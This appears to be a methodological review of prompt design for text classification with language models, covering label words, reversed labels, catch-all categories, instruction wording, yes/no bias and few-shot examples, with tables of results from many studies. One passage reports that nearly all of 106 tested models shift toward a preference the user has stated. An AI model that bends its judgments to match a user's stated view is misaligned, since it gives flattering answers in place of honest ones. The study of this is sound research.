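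The method's choice of words depended more on the model than on the dataset. For Llama 3, it picked "endorse" and "deny" on every stance dataset, but often picked different words for other models. The method also needs access to the model's neurons, which companies that host models don't normally provide. A researcher with a modest number of labelled texts can compare the candidate sets directly.

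### Words, letters, numbers and codes

Letters and codes avoid the unwanted associations of words, but they also lose the useful ones. In *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder*, Beskorovainyi (2026) tested a small classifier, not a chat model, that sorted 1,000 Russian requests into 18 kinds without definitions of the labels. One version of the classifier was 84.8% accurate when the labels were descriptive sentences, 42.8% with office slang and 10.4% with unexplained letter codes. Random guessing would give 5.6%.

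A chat model's prompt normally explains what each symbol stands for, so the loss is much smaller. Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben Zaken tested several kinds of symbol on Llama 3.3 70B in *SALSA* (2025). The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the prompt listed the meaning of each symbol. Using label-token scoring, they got these accuracies without labelled examples:

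| Symbol for "follows" | Symbol for "does not follow" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 91.3% |
| B | A | 90.2% |
| 0 | 1 | 90.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 89.1% |
| Y | N | 85.5% |

The test had only about 300 texts, so the first four rows differ by only a few texts. The researchers had expected "Y" and "N" to help because they suggest "yes" and "no", but this pair did worst of the five. After further training on the task, accuracy was between 94.2% and 95.4% with every pair.

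Other comparisons of words with symbols have had mixed results. Letters lowered accuracy by about five points in Cook and Song's zero-shot experiments. But in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B was slightly more accurate with letters than with words, and most accurate with neutral identifiers, which beat numbers by 6.5 points. The prompts in that study contained five labelled examples per category, which show the model what each symbol stands for. This may explain the difference from Cook and Song's result. Meaningful words can still help when there are examples. In one setting in *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion, they beat abstract labels regardless of the number of examples in the prompt.

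Numbers have a further disadvantage when categories form a scale, because people usually give higher numbers to better things. Wang and colleagues had ten frontier models rate 200 film reviews from 1 for very negative to 5 for very positive, and then reversed the scale in both the instruction and the examples. At a temperature of 0.7, they also ran the original prompt twice to measure chance variation. Here are five of the ten models:

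| Model | Labels changed by a rerun | Labels changed by reversing the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.5% | 13.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16.0% | 21.0% |

For all ten models, reversing the scale changed more labels than a rerun did, by 1.5 to 12.5 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant for six of them, including the first four in the table. Frontier models are still sensitive to which end of a scale has the high number, but much less than the results for small models might suggest.

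The study also reports that reversing the mapping changed more of Qwen3-8B's labels when they were words than when they were numbers, a difference of 59.5 points. This difference is hard to interpret because reversing word labels would mean calling a very negative review "very positive", which is a much stranger request than reversing a numerical scale.

### Labels with reversed meanings

Some researchers make that strange request on purpose, to see whether a model follows an instruction that contradicts the usual meaning of its labels. A reversed prompt for the film reviews might read: "Answer 'negative' if the writer would see the film again, and 'positive' otherwise." (Researchers can also swap labels through examples, which raises different questions and comes later.)

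Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, ran an early test of this kind. They used nine two-way datasets, with 100 texts from each and no examples in the prompt. An instruction assigned one of three kinds of label:

| Kind of label | For a positive review | For a negative review |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | "positive", "1" or "yes" | "negative", "0" or "no" |
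| Neutral | "foo" or "lake", for instance | "bar" or "river" |
| Reversed | "negative", "0" or "no" | "positive", "1" or "yes" |

Larger models generally did better with both natural and neutral labels. Small models lost accuracy when the labels were neutral, but the strongest OpenAI models of the time, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, lost almost none.

Larger models were not consistently more accurate with reversed labels. Accuracy rose with size in the OpenAI models and in Vicuna, an open chat model. It fell with size in Meta's OPT-IML, and in Flan-T5 it fell and then recovered. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML did significantly worse than random guessing, so they often kept to the ordinary meaning of the words. GPT-4 was 15.7 percentage points less accurate with reversed labels than with natural ones. The hardest reversal swapped the datasets' own category names, such as "positive" and "negative". GPT-4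 and ChatGPT averaged close to 50% accuracy on it, no better than guessing.

That average combines two opposite results. On film reviews, with "positive" and "negative" swapped, GPT-4 lost only five points and ChatGPT gained one, so both followed the instruction. On SICK, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4 lost 99 points and ChatGPT lost 96, so rather than guessing, they must have ignored the instruction and given nearly every pair its ordinary label.

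Asking the models to think step by step helped on the inference tasks but made little difference on sentiment, and it lowered ChatGPT's accuracy on all three sentiment datasets. Even with step-by-step prompting, GPT-4's average was 24.3 points lower with the reversed category names than with the natural ones. Li, Yan and colleagues suggest that inference takes more reasoning and so leaves the models less capacity to reverse the labels. Task difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though, because ChatGPT handled the reversal well on one of two datasets about whether sentences mean the same thing but lost a lot of accuracy on the other.

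Newer models can have the same problem. When Berdichevsky and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to use "N" for "follows" and "Y" for "does not follow", its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 44.7%. Further training on the task with the reversed symbols raised its accuracy to 94.0%.

Mishra and colleagues, whose results for Mistral 7B appear above, also tested Llama 3.3 70B on codebooks that attached each definition to a different category name. On three datasets, its answers matched the original labels more often than the new definitions. The rates were 57.0% and 24.5% on 200 protest reports, 45.0% and 24.5% on reports of political violence, and 49.5% and 0% on sentences from party platforms, which had 49 categories. On the first two datasets, it still followed the new definitions more often than Mistral 7B did. The prompts never told the model to expect unusual meanings, so it may have treated the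 definitions as a mistake. That is less likely when a prompt explicitly tells the model to answer "negative" for a positive review. Llama 3.3 70B also dates from 2024, and the strongest models of late 2026 may handle reversed words much better.

Few researchers would reverse their labels, but many codebooks give a familiar word an unusual definition, which creates a milder conflict. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, suggest a simple check. They replace every category name with a code such as "L001", leave the definitions unchanged, and compare the F1 scores for each category:

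$$\Delta_k = F1_k(\text{name}) - F1_k(\text{code})$$

A negative difference suggests that the name makes the model depart from the definition. A positive difference means that the name helps, though possibly because the model relies on it instead of the rules.

### "Neutral", "other" and "unclear"

Adding a catch-all category changes the task, because it fits some texts better than the categories they would otherwise have to go in. The usual names for it also mean different things. "Neutral" means the text takes no side, "other" means it belongs to a category missing from the list, and "unclear" means it gives too little information. The thin-plot review both complains and recommends, so it doesn't clearly fit any of these.

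The new option can also move texts between the old categories. In label-token scoring, the ratio of two labels' probabilities depends only on their own scores *z*, the products **w**ᵢ · **h** from which the model computes the probabilities:

$$\frac{P(\text{positive})}{P(\text{negative})}=\exp(z_{\text{positive}}-z_{\text{negative}})$$

If the researcher only added "neutral" to the words being compared, texts from either category could become "neutral", but none could switch between "positive" and "negative". The prompt also has to mention the new option, though, which changes **h** and therefore the scores for both original labels. A table of each text's label before and after the addition shows how often texts switch between "positive" and "negative".

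Models can use a catch-all category too much or too little. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), GPT and Grok models labeled far too many Bengali social media posts "Other" when human annotators had chosen specific topics such as technology or education. They also tended to label posts neutral when the wording expressed a sentiment. Most of the posts were neutral, so accuracy remained high, but the problem showed in the F1 scores.

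*AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* included the category "no reason" for people who gave no reason for taking part in a survey. GPT-4o returned no label for over 60% of the answers that human coders had put in this category. It may have treated answers without a reason as belonging to no category. A score that leaves out missing labels would hide most of this failure.

Tai and Li traced similar errors to the codebook. They had Llama 3.3 70B sort reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve categories, one of which was "other". The model correctly labeled only 42% of the reports that belonged in "other" and labeled 30% of them "assassination". The codebook reserved "other" for events that were "not easily categorized", which gave little reason to use that label. It also allowed "assassination" for any body found with bullet wounds, even without evidence that the killer had singled out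 the victim.

They rewrote both rules. "Other" now applied when the report gave too little information about the attacker and the target, or when the event fitted no other category, and "assassination" now required evidence of deliberate targeting. On 1,045 texts not used in the rewriting, macro-F1 barely changed, but the F1 for "other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535. The F1 for "riot" also rose, from 0.725 to 0.771, although its own rule had not changed, probably because the model labelled fewer riots "other".

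A second codebook had the opposite problem. It sorted politicians' statements about European summits by whether they claimed credit, shared credit, shifted blame or were only descriptive. Of the 70 statements that Llama labelled "descriptive", 29 belonged in other categories. One rule put statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do under "descriptive", but another allowed statements about future actions to count as giving credit. After Tai and Li limited the first rule to statements that gave nobody credit, macro-F1 rose from 0.651 to 0.679.

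Gemma 4 31B also did better with the revised rules for violence reports, but the revised rule for "descriptive" did not help it as much as it helped Llama. Tai and Li wrote another revision to fix Gemma's errors on the summit statements. This revision raised Gemma's F1 for shared credit by 0.044 but lowered Llama's macro-F1 by 0.035.

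## Sentence form, framing and layout of the instruction

A researcher who has settled the category definitions and the label words still has to phrase the instruction and lay it out. Most of these choices should leave the answer alone, but reversing a yes-or-no question should reverse it. For the film reviews, the possible changes include these:

| Change | Example | What should happen to the answer |
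|---|---|---|
| Question instead of command | "Is the review positive or negative?" instead of "Decide whether the review is positive or negative" | Nothing |
| Conversational tone | "Have a look at this review. Would you call it positive or negative?" | Nothing |
| Assigned role | "You are a film critic" before the instruction | Nothing, unless the role implies a standard |
| Layout | A heading, or "REVIEW:" instead of "Review:" | Nothing |
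| Reversed question | "Is the review negative?" instead of "Is the review positive?" | "Yes" becomes "no", and "no" becomes "yes" |
| Suggestive question | "The review is negative, right?" instead of "Is the review negative?" | Nothing, although the wording hints at "yes" |

### Question or command, formal or conversational

Sentence form could matter because different kinds of text follow questions and commands in the training data. A question often gets a full sentence, while a command with a list of options is more likely to get only the chosen option. Tone could have a similar effect, since formal instructions resemble annotation guidelines and casual ones resemble online chat. Both sentence form and tone might change the form of the reply rather than how the model interprets the text.

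Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 versions of an instruction, ten formal and ten conversational, and ran them at temperature 0 on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to sort 500 questions from the TREC dataset by the type of answer they call for: number, location, person, description, entity or abbreviation. Accuracy varied widely:

| Model | Tone | Average | Worst prompt | Best prompt |
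|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Formal | 0.737 | 0.628 | 0.808 |
| GPT-4o mini | Conversational | 0.699 | 0.546 | 0.796 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Formal | 0.595 | 0.392 | 0.716 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Conversational | 0.560 | 0.412 | 0.756 |

Formal prompts scored about 4 points higher on average, but prompts of the same tone differed from each other by far more. With only ten prompts per tone, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points for GPT-4o mini and 4 for Llama, so the results don't establish that tone matters.

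GPT-4o mini's best prompt began "Examine the meaning of the question and identify the type of answer". Its worst used the question "If someone asks the following question, what kind of answer are they expecting", and both then listed the same six options. The first is a command and the second a question, but their content also differs, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of grammar. The first tells the model to examine the meaning, while the second is about what an imaginary person expects. Someone who asks "What does NASA stand for?" expects a full name, so "abbreviation" may seem the wrong choice under the second prompt.

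The JudgeSense pair "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Fact-check the statement below" comes closer, but "fact-check" may imply a stricter check. The benchmark's average for that task also covers other pairs.

GPT-4o mini answered 131 more of the 500 questions correctly with its best prompt than with its worst, which is too many to blame on chance at temperature 0. Two prompts typically disagreed on about 29% of questions for this model, but Liu did not rerun any prompt, so nobody knows how much of that disagreement is noise. The paper's introduction also gives an accuracy range for TREC, 0.61 to 0.90, that doesn't match the results for either model.

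#### Why fact-checking looked more stable

In Liu's second task, the models rated 1,200 statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact on a six-step scale from "true" to "pants on fire", again with 20 prompts. The score varied little, from 0.755 to 0.770 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.692 to 0.721 for Llama. Liu concludes that a model's factual knowledge keeps its answers stable, while wording can matter more in tasks that depend on interpretation.

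The difference may come from the label definitions or the scoring rather than from factual knowledge. The PolitiFact prompts defined every label, while the TREC prompts only listed the category names. The PolitiFact scoring was also more lenient, giving about 0.8 to a rating one step from the correct one, so labels could move between neighboring ratings with little effect on the score.

When Liu counted only identical labels, pairs of PolitiFact prompts agreed on 46–71% of statements. GPT-4o mini's agreement on TREC averaged about 71%, so individual labels were no more stable on PolitiFact than on TREC, although agreement varied less between pairs of prompts.

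Taking a majority vote across several prompts made the TREC labels more consistent. For GPT-4o mini, average agreement rose from 0.71 between single prompts to nearly 0.9 between votes of five prompts and 0.95 between votes of ten. Liu also reports that using ten prompts raised accuracy by about 9%, at ten times the cost. Some of the extra agreement may come from overlap, because two random groups of ten from the same 20 prompts share five prompts on average.

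Both models date from 2024, and one person wrote all the prompts. The study is good evidence that wording can matter a lot when a small model has to infer what the categories mean, but much weaker evidence about a current frontier model given a codebook.

### Roles and politeness

A role can legitimately change the labels if it sets a standard. One prompt in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee et al., 2026) began with "You are a strict safety evaluator". A model that flags more texts after reading "strict" is following its instructions. "You are a text classifier" sets no such standard, so any effect would have to come from the kind of writing the model associates with the role.

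Hwang and colleagues kept the roles in their prompts the same throughout, so their results don't show what effect the roles had. Çelebi and Penczynski varied the role, and it made very little difference once the prompt contained a full codebook.

"Please" adds nothing to the task, but polite requests are often phrased as questions about ability. A model asked "Could you tell me whether the review is positive?" may begin its reply with "Yes, of course", which a program could misread as the classification if the labels are "yes" and "no". One of Liu's conversational PolitiFact prompts was "Can you help me check if this statement is true?" The conversational prompts averaged 0.764 for GPT-4o mini and 0.705 for Llama, compared with 0.763 and 0.712 for the formal ones. This is only indirect evidence about politeness, because the two sets of prompts also differed in other ways and the scoring was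 lenient.

### Headings, spacing and capitals

Layout changes the tokens the model receives. "Review:", "REVIEW:" and "Review :" look much the same to a person but produce different tokens and so a different **h**. A space at the end of the prompt can have a large effect because many models use tokens that join a word to the space before it. If the prompt already ends in a space, the usual token for "positive" no longer fits. Headings may help the model tell the instruction from the text, but they may also encourage a formatted reply that the researcher's program can't read.

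The best-known result comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which varied separators, capitals and spacing while keeping the words the same. On LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy differed by up to 76 points between layouts, a figure that recent papers such as *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) still cite. That is a maximum, not a typical effect, and it comes from a base model whose prompts contained labelled examples. The separators between examples can have effects of their own.

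Liu quotes an accuracy range of 3.6% to 80.4% from the same work. Random guessing would score above 3.6% on most classification tasks, so the worst layout probably kept the model from giving a usable label rather than changing how it interpreted the texts.

Later studies found smaller effects from layout. *Prompt Design at Scale* describes a 2024 comparison of plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. No format was best everywhere, and GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5 but still affected. In Çelebi and Penczynski's tests with full codebooks, layout made almost no significant difference to GPT 5.4's accuracy.

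*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) covers 140,000 replies from four chat models to prompts that asked for the answer in different formats. The models differed sharply in their sensitivity to format. Unreadable replies accounted for much of the difference in accuracy, so part of the apparent effect of format comes from how replies are scored.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) is less optimistic, arguing that standard instruction tuning raises average performance but leaves prompt sensitivity largely intact. For example, it cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. The concern is fair for the chat models of 2023, but the newer results suggest that more capable models and fuller instructions have reduced this sensitivity.

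### Reversed questions

A moderator could ask a model "Is this post acceptable?" or "Is this post unacceptable?" If the answer is "yes" to both or "no" to both, the model has contradicted itself. One possible cause is a leaning toward one of the two words. Let *a* measure how strongly the model favors "acceptable" for a post, and let *b* be its leaning toward "yes". A simple model of the two answers is

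$$P(\text{yes}\mid\text{acceptable?})=\sigma(a+b),\qquad P(\text{yes}\mid\text{unacceptable?})=\sigma(-a+b)$$

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns a score into a probability. Suppose the model leans toward "no", with *b* = −0.5. For a clearly acceptable post with *a* = 2, the probability of "yes" is 82% for the first question and 8% for the reversed one, so the answers are consistent. For a borderline post with *a* = 0.2, the probabilities are 43% and 33%, and the likelier answer is "no" both times. Contradictions of this kind occur when *a* is closer to zero than *b* is.

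In moderation, a model's leaning toward "no" leads to more removals if the moderator asks whether posts are acceptable, and fewer if the moderator asks whether they are unacceptable.

#### How often models contradict themselves

Hwang and colleagues put both versions of a question to 14 models on four tasks. For example, they asked whether a text was "toxic" and whether it was "non-toxic". Every prompt told the model to think step by step and give a one-sentence reason before its answer. These are the percentages of contradictory pairs for seven of the models:

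| Model | Truthfulness | Help with a harmful goal | Toxicity | Grammar | Average | "Yes" answers above or below half (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4 | 80.1 | 34.2 | 91.6 | 66.3 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 7.9 | +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7 | 63.0 | 44.9 | 45.4 | 59.5 | −18.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 7.0 | +2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 10.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 7.6 | −0.6 |
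| GPT-5-mini | 6.1 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 5.7 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 5.8 | −1.4 |

Random answers would contradict each other half the time, so the two smallest models did worse than chance. The larger models were far more consistent, but all of them contradicted themselves sometimes. Hwang and colleagues also ran GPT-5-mini three times on identical prompts and found disagreement on only 0.8% of items, so random variation between runs explains little of its 5.7% inconsistency.

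A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one question in each pair, and so to half of all questions, whatever the texts are. A share of "yes" answers well above or below half shows a bias toward one answer, but a share close to half doesn't prove consistency. Llama 3.2 1B contradicted itself on most items, yet it answered "yes" to almost exactly half of the questions because it said "yes" to both questions in a pair about as often as it said "no" to both.

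Leaning toward one answer also explains only some of GPT-5-mini's contradictions, since its results imply that about 3.6% of items got "no" twice and about 1.9% got "yes" twice. Vague criteria may account for some of the contradictions. In one case, GPT-5 was asked whether a response about a video game that glorified violence against civilians gave "actionable, concrete guidance". It answered "yes" and cited the details. When asked whether the response avoided giving such guidance, it also answered "yes" and cited the lack of detail. The prompt didn't define how much detail counts as concrete.

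#### Do models lean toward "yes" or "no"?

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reports that models lean toward "no" in English, whereas people tend to agree with survey questions. Braun tested five models on 3,394 English items from legal texts. All five shifted toward the option corresponding to "no" when a yes-or-no question replaced a choice between two named options. GPT-4o chose that option 1,265 times in the original format and 2,145 times in the yes-or-no format. But the original question always listed the other option first, which may have favored it.

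Braun's other prompts allow a better test. They asked the models whether they agreed with a statement and whether they disagreed with it, so the two rates of "yes" should add up to 100%:

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 59.0% | 126% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 41.7% | 78.4% | 120% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.3% | 52.7% | 128% |
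| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0% | 92.1% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 56.5% | 98% |

This calculation, applied to Braun's counts, shows four of the models leaning toward "yes" and GPT-4o hardly leaning at all. Braun reached the opposite conclusion by comparing "no" answers to the "disagree" question with choices of the second option in the original question, but answering "no" to "disagree" corresponds to the first option. The recalculated pattern fits the results of Hwang and colleagues, in which Llama models leaned toward "yes" and OpenAI's models leaned slightly toward "no". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also found that the direction depends on the model.

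#### The word, its position and the verdict

A model's leaning toward "no" might come from the word itself, from its place in "Answer yes or no", or from a tendency to reject things. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these causes in ten frontier models. Huang asked the models whether they approved of or opposed an action in a moral dilemma, varied the order of "yes" and "no", then repeated the test with letters in place of the words.

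On a scale from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes"), Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 when "yes" came first. Huang attributes −0.70 of this to the word itself and −0.21 to the order, so the score was −0.49 when "no" came first. Reasoning moved the score with "yes" first 0.70 closer to zero, to −0.21.

GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning scored only −0.08, so a test with reversed questions would have made it look almost unbiased. But with letters as labels, it favored the affirmative verdict by 0.42. In yes-or-no questions, a tendency to avoid the word "yes" may have cancelled out this preference.

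An annotator should expect much smaller leanings than these, which came from moral dilemmas with no agreed answer. Huang found that the effect was largest where the model was nearly evenly split between answers and disappeared where it clearly favored one, as the formula for borderline posts would predict. Letting the models state their decisions in their own words also avoided the problem. Two other models read the decisions from these replies and agreed on 99.3% of them.

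*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) found a cruder failure in four small open models. They agreed with about a quarter of proposals that someone "should" do something, and with about a quarter of the same proposals reworded with "should not". Rejecting both versions can be coherent if the action is permitted but not required, but human coders found that reasoning in only one of 198 responses from the study's 16 models. Similarly, in classification, answering "no" to both "Is the review positive?" and "Is the review negative?" is a contradiction only if every review has to be one or the other.

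### Wording that suggests an answer

An instruction can unintentionally hint at a label. "Check whether this post contains hate speech" mentions only one of the two possible outcomes, which may make a model more likely to choose it. Unlike a neutral rewording, this instruction contains a clue about the answer, even if the clue is worthless.

*FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of naming a category in the question. Nine open models sorted legal, financial and medical texts, choosing from four options for each text. Accuracy was 55–62% with a neutral question, 70–90% with prompts that favored the correct option, and 48–62% with prompts that favored a wrong one. When the only hint was the option named in the question, Gemma 3 4B scored 89.5% if that option was correct and 29.3% if it was wrong. The named option had much less effect on the larger Llama 3.1 70B, which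 scored 67.3% and 61.0%.

In the yes-or-no version, the models' average accuracy was 52–61%, and guessing would give 50%. No model answered every question about any text correctly, but this is less worrying because each text came with at least 54 questions. Even a model that got each question right 95% of the time, independently, would get all 54 right for only 6% of texts.

A prompt can also emphasize one category while still listing them all. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025), three small models classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Qwen3-4B found 81% of the contradictions with a neutral prompt, 97% with one that emphasized contradiction and 54% with one that emphasized uncertainty. Its overall accuracy was 85.8%, 86.4% and 75.4%, respectively. The emphasis on contradiction barely changed accuracy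 but would have changed a researcher's estimate of how common contradictions are. Across four prompts, 24% of Qwen3-4B's labels changed at least once, compared with 57% for the weakest model, SmolLM2.

Leading questions make some models agree more and others less. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about personal choices such as a cat's name. Changing "Is Luna the better choice?" to "Luna is the better choice, right?" raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of agreement by 4 points but lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's by 28. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. Newer models seem to resist leading questions but still go along with a preference the user has stated.

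The measured effect also depends on which neutral question is used for comparison. Averaged over all the models, "right?" lowered agreement by 7.1 points compared with asking whether Luna was the better choice, by 1.4 compared with a question that named both options, and by 17.0 compared with "Should I go with Luna?" These choices have no correct answer, so the effects are probably larger than they would be for texts with a clear label.

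## Adding labelled examples

A researcher can describe the categories in an instruction, show them through labelled examples, or do both. The few-shot prompt for the film reviews contained "Warm, funny and beautifully acted", labelled positive, and "Two hours I will never get back", labelled negative. Those two examples supply some of the information the model needs:

| Information | What the two examples supply | When they add little |
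|---|---|---|
| Reply format | A single word follows "Label:" | The instruction or a schema already fixes the format |
| Label set | "positive" and "negative" each appear once | The instruction lists the labels |
| Kind of text | Short, informal opinions of films | The model already handles such texts well |
| Category boundary | Almost nothing, since both reviews are clear | A codebook already covers the unclear cases |

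If examples raise accuracy, you can't tell from the accuracy figure alone which of these gaps they filled. A model can score higher just because it has learned to answer in one word, even if it understands the categories no better than before.

### How one review can settle a boundary

Any sensible definition of "positive" gives the two clear reviews the same labels, so they don't help with the thin-plot review. A third example can:

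```
Review: The dialogue creaks, but I'd happily sit through it again
Label: positive
```

This review also criticises the film's craft but says the writer wants to see it again, and the "positive" label implies that wanting to see it again counts for more. If the codebook defined "positive" as praise for the craft, the correct label would be "negative", and the example would push the model toward labelling the thin-plot review "negative" too.

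The simplified formula for vague prompts gives an idea of how much one example could matter. With equal weights on two readings of "positive", willingness to watch again and good craft, it gave the thin-plot review a 0.58 probability of being positive. Suppose that an example *x*₁ with label *y*₁ changes the weight of each reading *t* by Bayes' rule:

$$P(t\mid\text{prompt},x_1,y_1)\propto P(t\mid\text{prompt})\,P(y_1\mid x_1,t)$$

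A clear example's label is about equally probable under both readings, so the weights stay at one half. If the borderline example has the same probability of being positive as the thin-plot review, 0.95 under the first reading and 0.20 under the second, labelling it positive raises the first reading's weight to 0.83. The thin-plot review's overall probability of being positive then rises to 0.82. These numbers are also invented, and a real model may not follow Bayes' rule.

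One example usually fits several rules. The creaking-dialogue review also fits the rule that whatever follows "but" decides the label. To exclude that rule, the researcher could add "I'd see it again, though the story makes no sense", also labelled positive.

OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* includes a similar sample prompt, which asks a model to sort product reviews into positive, negative and neutral but doesn't define "neutral". One of its three examples labels "Battery life is okay, but the ear pads feel cheap" as neutral, which gives the model some reason to label the thin-plot review neutral too. But both halves of the headphone review are mild, so the example doesn't show how to label a review that contains strong praise and a strong complaint.

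### Four examples on five datasets

Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, compared prompts with no examples and with four examples on a large model, GPT-5.2, and a small one, Qwen3-8B. The basic prompt listed the labels without defining them. The models either answered directly or reasoned step by step first. These are the macro-F1 scores, in percent, without and with the examples:

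| Dataset and task | GPT-5.2, direct | GPT-5.2, step by step | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen3-8B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, four news topics | 87.9 → 88.5 | 86.7 → 88.1 | 78.3 → 86.0 | 83.9 → 85.0 |
| TREC, six question types | 92.6 → 93.4 | 92.3 → 93.4 | 81.8 → 78.3 | 76.0 → 85.9 |
| SST-2, film review sentiment | 95.3 → 96.0 | 95.3 → 96.2 | 92.9 → 93.8 | 90.6 → 92.8 |
| SemEval-2018, irony in tweets | 85.9 → 86.7 | 86.0 → 89.2 | 44.0 → 60.7 | 66.1 → 78.2 |
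| iSarcasmEval, sarcasm in tweets | 75.0 → 76.0 | 75.3 → 78.2 | 32.0 → 42.3 | 53.0 → 63.1 |

Guo and colleagues describe GPT-5.2's gains as typically 1–3% and Qwen3-8B's as often above 10%. Those percentages are relative to the score without examples, so the 16.6-point rise from 44.0 to 60.7 counts as 37.8%. GPT-5.2 gained an average of 0.8 points when answering directly and 1.9 points when reasoning first. Qwen3-8B gained more than 10 points in four of its ten comparisons.

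Some of GPT-5.2's gains are small enough that they could be due to chance. For example, its accuracy on TREC with direct answers rose by 0.6 points, or three questions out of 500. The scores without examples are averages of five runs at a temperature of 0.9, while those with examples appear to come from single runs, since each accuracy corresponds to a whole number of correctly classified texts. Still, all ten of GPT-5.2's scores rose, which would be unlikely if examples made no difference.

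A model can also remain too inaccurate to be useful after a large relative gain. When Qwen3-8B answered directly, adding examples raised its accuracy on the iSarcasmEval tweets from 32.1% to 43.9%, still below the 50% expected from a coin toss. On irony and sarcasm, combining examples with step-by-step reasoning worked much better than using either alone, perhaps because the examples showed what the annotators counted as sarcasm and the reasoning helped the model apply that standard.

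The one loss, on TREC, was 3.5 points of macro-F1, a relative drop of 4.3%. Guo and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-8B overfitted to the examples, relying too much on their particular features. Another possible cause is that four examples leave at least two of TREC's six categories without one. On AG News, where four examples can cover every category, the same model gained 7.8 points. But missing categories can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B gained 10 points on TREC when it reasoned first. Repeating the test with six examples, one per category, would help to separate the two explanations.

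### Which texts to show

The simplest choice is a random draw of labelled texts. It avoids the researcher's own preferences but can miss rare categories. If 2.7% of posts are unsafe, as in the Bluesky sample, a random draw of 20 contains no unsafe post 58% of the time. Choosing one example per category prevents this, but it also makes rare categories look more common than they are. (The balance of labels in the examples has effects of its own, which a later section covers.)

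Typical examples of each category are easy to label but show little about the boundaries between categories. Borderline examples show more, but human annotators disagree most on them, so their labels need a second check. The researcher has to exclude all examples in the prompt from the texts used to measure accuracy, because the prompt contains their labels.

All these methods can produce a fixed list that goes into every prompt. Retrieval instead chooses new examples for each text. Masri, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Small Language Models and Small Reasoning Language Models*, used it to sort messages from Linux servers by severity, on a scale from 0 for an emergency to 7 for debugging information. Their procedure was as follows:

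1. Convert each of 37,419 labelled messages into a vector of 768 numbers with an embedding model, which gives similar texts similar vectors.
2. Store the vectors in a searchable index.
3. Convert the new message into a vector with the same embedding model.
4. Find the five labelled messages whose vectors are closest to it.
5. Add those five messages and their labels to the zero-shot prompt, and ask for the severity of the new message.

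Closeness here is the ordinary distance between two vectors **e** and **e**′:

$$d(\mathbf{e},\mathbf{e}')=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{768}(e_i-e'_i)^2}$$

They compared retrieval with five fixed examples and with none, on 9,355 other messages:

| Model | No examples | Five fixed | Five retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 27.1% | 56.0% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.6% | 43.3% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.5% | 28.9% | 88.1% |
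| Gemma 3 4B | 4.8% | 41.1% | 81.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.1% | 20.3% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.1% | 33.2% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.0% | 0.0% | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.5% | 17.6% | 3.2% |
| Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning | 9.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A model that always gave the rarest severity level in the data would score about 5%, so a model that scores 0.1% must mostly be writing unreadable replies or answering "0", a level that never occurs. Some of the gain from examples therefore probably came from teaching the model which replies were acceptable. Gemma 3 1B's score of 20.3% with fixed examples is about what it would get by always answering "6", the most common level.

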